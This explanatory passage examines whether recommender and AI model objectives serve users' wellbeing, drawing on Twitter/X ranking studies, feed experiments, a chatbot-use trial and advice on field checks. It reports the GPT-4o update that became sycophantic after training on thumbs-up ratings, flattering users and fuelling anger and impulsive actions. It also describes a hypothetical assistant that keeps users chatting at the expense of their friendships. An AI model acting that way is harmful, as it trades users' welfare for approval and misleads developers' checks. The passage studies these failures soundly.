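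Suppose the developer also wants users to keep seeing their friends, which none of the three hypotheses includes. If B is available, the assistant gives it an expected value of 0.96, because B provides both long chats and a solved problem. Asking could add at most 0.04, so the assistant may not ask, even if the long chats are replacing evenings with friends. More statements of the same kind would only make it more confident. A limit on how far the assistant can move from its base policy would still restrict the harm, because the limit does not depend on anyone having thought of friendship.

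## Checking deployed systems against users' lives

Once people use a system, researchers can compare its objective with how those people fare. For some systems, researchers know much of the objective and do not have to infer it from the system's choices. Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products each user sees, are the clearest case, because their developers write the ranking formula.

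### How engagement becomes a ranking score

Social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out, so they benefit when people stay longer and see more ads. Most large platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Trained models predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

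score = Σ (weight of action) × P(user takes action)

In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics gives some of the weights as Twitter first published them. If a retweet counts as 1, a like counts as 0.5, a reply as 27, and a reply that the post's author answers as 75. Using the first three weights, we can score two invented posts:

| Post | P(like) | P(retweet) | P(reply) | Score |
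|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's good news | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| An insult aimed at the user's political party | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.83 |

The insult scores four times as high because the user is more likely to reply to it, even if only to object. Narayanan notes that the formula also gives a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". But a user who argues with a post and never clicks the button will probably see more posts like it.

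The published objective is incomplete because Twitter withheld the trained models that predict the probabilities. Platforms also often change their weights. X released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model based on the language model Grok now predicts the engagements, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions.

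### Engagement and stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of accounts.

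Participants then read both sets in a random order that mixed the two. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the effect of engagement-based ranking compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD):

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
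| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 SD each), and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (0.17 SD). But readers also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD) and slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall. Engagement and stated preference conflicted only on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking, so a developer who looked only at time spent would have missed this conflict.

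Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common, and readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different from those under engagement-based ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline contained much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side.

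Ranking by stated preference also has practical drawbacks. Users answer survey questions far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict, and a platform may lose revenue if people spend less time on it. Milli and colleagues could choose from only twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement-based ranking had selected. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might therefore find civil ones from the other political side. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time.

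A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the ranking with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers asked 715 American users of X how important 19 values, such as tradition and caring, were to them, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. For each person, they calculated the rank correlation between the importance of the values and how strongly they appeared in posts, and between their importance and how much they made the ranking promote a post. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The second correlation, with what the ranking promoted, was −0.15. It was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was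 slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain the difference. The posts people liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues report that X has weighted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes. That is half the ratio in the first published formula, but it would still rank the insult above the friend's news. The evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from 961 engagements by 149 people, few of them replies, and the researchers have not tested whether replying causes the mismatch.

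Neither study measured how people's lives were going.

### Experiments that measured wellbeing

To find out whether ranking affects wellbeing, researchers have to change what people see and track them over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on subjective wellbeing.

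The experiment could easily have missed an effect on wellbeing smaller than about 0.1 SD. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the margin of error for other outcomes in this group was around 0.1 SD either way.

The largest of these experiments lasted six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. They measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, five questions about how often people feel cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

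The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.03 SD, but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They also made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse (0.04 SD), mostly because of two rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. An objective that is better for society can therefore be slightly worse for users, and engagement can rise or fall.

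Feelings in the moment seem easier to change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X that varied how many posts they saw expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased sadness and anger, but changing their number had no significant effect on how often people reposted or liked posts, so a platform tracking only reposts and likes would have missed the emotional effect.

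The results are compatible because a post can make someone angry for a minute without affecting how rested they feel that month, and people have many other sources of happiness and distress. Stray and colleagues could also change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. For a hedonist, the minutes of anger still count, even if they are too few to affect a monthly survey.

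In some experiments, participants answer questions about the platform rather than about their lives. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a diversified feed that reduced the influence of extreme users. Participants reported weekly on the quality of discussion, hostility between parties and their experience of the platform. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts while people continued to enjoy the platform. This is encouraging, but people can enjoy a platform without faring well in their lives.

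### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

AI assistants have less transparent objectives than recommender systems, because a language model's internal objective may differ from the rewards used to train it. But developers know those rewards, and OpenAI has described what happened when it added a new one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives examples that go beyond flattery, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

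OpenAI had trained the update with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real problem, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

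The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. The model's answers generally did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on the release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

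The trial with users had a control group, but its main measures were too similar to the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on thumbs-up makes the model more agreeable, and a trial that counts thumbs-up will record this as an improvement. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. The same thing happened in Liang and colleagues' shopping simulations. A later measure, such as whether users regretted acting on the advice, would have been more likely to detect the harm.

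OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses. This should reduce the reward for flattery that users later regret. But long-term satisfaction would then become a training target, and the company would need another measure to check it. The episode is strong evidence that ratings can mislead developers, but it does not show how much harm resulted, because OpenAI reported no data on how the update affected users' lives.

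### A four-week trial of chatbot use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI studied users' lives more directly. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

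The study had four main measures, all from questionnaires:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4.
- Time with family, friends and other people, from 0 to 5.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it, from 1 to 5.
- Problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. About half the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. The researchers first measured dependence a week into the study, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days.

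People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with less social contact, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. This is the study's most worrying result, but it does not establish that heavy use caused the harm, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the study also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

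For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If talking longer makes people lonelier, a comparison at equal use leaves out that part of the voice's effect. A developer deciding whether to offer the voice needs to know its total effect, which comes from comparing everyone in each group without adjusting for use.

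At equal levels of use, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Whether personal conversations were better or worse for them therefore depends on how we weigh loneliness against dependence.

### Testing answers and measuring lives

These measures differ in how close they are to welfare:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
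|---|---|---|
| Tests for sycophancy | The text of answers | What users do after reading them |
| Thumbs-up ratings | A reaction to one answer | Consequences that come later |
| Time spent | Behaviour | Whether users are glad of it |
| The loneliness scale in Fang and colleagues' study | Users' reports about their lives | Effects on other people |

Tests of answers are still useful. A developer can run thousands of them before release, without exposing anyone to a bad model, and can see which answers caused a low score. To test for flattery, a developer might describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view and check whether the model sides with whoever is asking.

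A benchmark that rates answers for their effect on wellbeing depends on somebody's theory of which answers are good for people. For example, it might penalise an assistant for encouraging a lonely user to keep talking. That would be right if the conversation replaced an evening with friends, but not if the user would otherwise have been alone, and the same assistant could have both kinds of user. Developers can check the theory by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant with different scores and measuring whether the higher-scoring version leaves its users better off.

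### How to run a field check

A developer who wants to know whether a change to an assistant improves users' lives should first name the indicator and say when and how they will measure it. Otherwise, they can easily measure many things and report whichever improved. If the change does nothing and they test ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered mental health as a primary outcome of its six-month experiment, so the researchers had to report that it did not change.

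Naming an indicator in advance can commit researchers to a bad one. Stray and colleagues registered the wrong combination of questions for social trust, and a software fault spoiled one of their engagement measures. They reported these problems and gave results for both versions of the trust measure, which is better than hiding the mistake or reporting only the registered version.

Researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect they need to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, they need about 16/d² people in each. That is 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.1 SD, but nearly 18,000 for 0.03 SD. Measuring everyone at the start reduces these numbers, because researchers can then allow for existing differences. A small effect can matter when a system has hundreds of millions of users, but finding it is expensive.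 The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking for four months at about $50,000. In a lecture summarised in SICSS's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, described further burdens, including constructing the outcome measures, building the filters and coordinating several institutions.

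Researchers can then assign people to versions at random, so that they don't mistake differences between heavy and light users for effects of the system. Measuring the effect of having an assistant at all requires some people to go without one. Researchers cannot easily forbid people to use a public product, but they can offer free access or payment to a random half and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. The effect is harder to detect this way, because some people will ignore the offer and others will use an assistant anyway.

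Paying existing users to stop using a system tests something different from giving it to new users. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching on X's algorithm shifted some political opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. An assistant might likewise leave users with habits or debts after they stop using it. A complete check would include both new users and people who stop.

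Following people for months guards against mistaking early pleasure for a lasting benefit. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But developers may replace a model before the results arrive. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a six-month trial would have covered two or three. Developers could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version, though its members would miss any improvements. Another option is to test a behavior that persists across updates, such as whether the assistant suggests ending a conversation once it has solved the problem.

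Researchers must also keep in touch with people who leave. In the invented example, users leave in both A (problem solved) and D (problem unsolved). Suppose that a new version of the assistant drives more users away with their problems unsolved:

| Version | A | B | C | D | Average satisfaction of those who stay | Average satisfaction of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
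| New | 30% | 36% | 4% | 30% | 6.9 | 5.8 |

A survey inside the app would reach only those who stay and record a small improvement, although users are much worse off on average.

Getting every user to answer a survey is hard. In the six-month experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Losses were similar across the groups, which is reassuring. Everyone saw unaltered feeds for at least two weeks after joining, so people who left in the first week could not have been reacting to the new rankings. But people may leave each group for different reasons even when the losses are similar in size. If a fifth of a group does not answer a 0 to 10 question, the missing answers could move its average anywhere within a two-point range, which is far larger than most effects. Paying for follow-up calls to a random sample of those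 who left may be a better use of money than recruiting more people at the start.

A system can also affect people who never use it. A user's long chats may leave a partner alone in the evening, and a change in ranking may lead politicians and journalists to write differently. Stray and colleagues could not measure such effects, because they changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users. To detect them, researchers can assign whole households, workplaces or towns to one version and survey non-users as well. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same place resemble one another. With 50 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the sample must be about twice as large. Surveying non-users also requires their consent, which a developer cannot obtain through its app.

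Developers should keep the welfare indicator out of training, so that the system doesn't learn to raise the indicator without improving users' lives. This means giving up data that might have made the system better. Developers must also avoid using the indicator too often to choose between versions, because this has some of the same effect as training on it. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally good versions on 400 users each and releases the one whose users report the highest life satisfaction. By luck alone, the winner will appear about 0.09 standard deviations better than average. The developer can remove this error by testing the winner again on new users, but this requires a second trial and delays the release.
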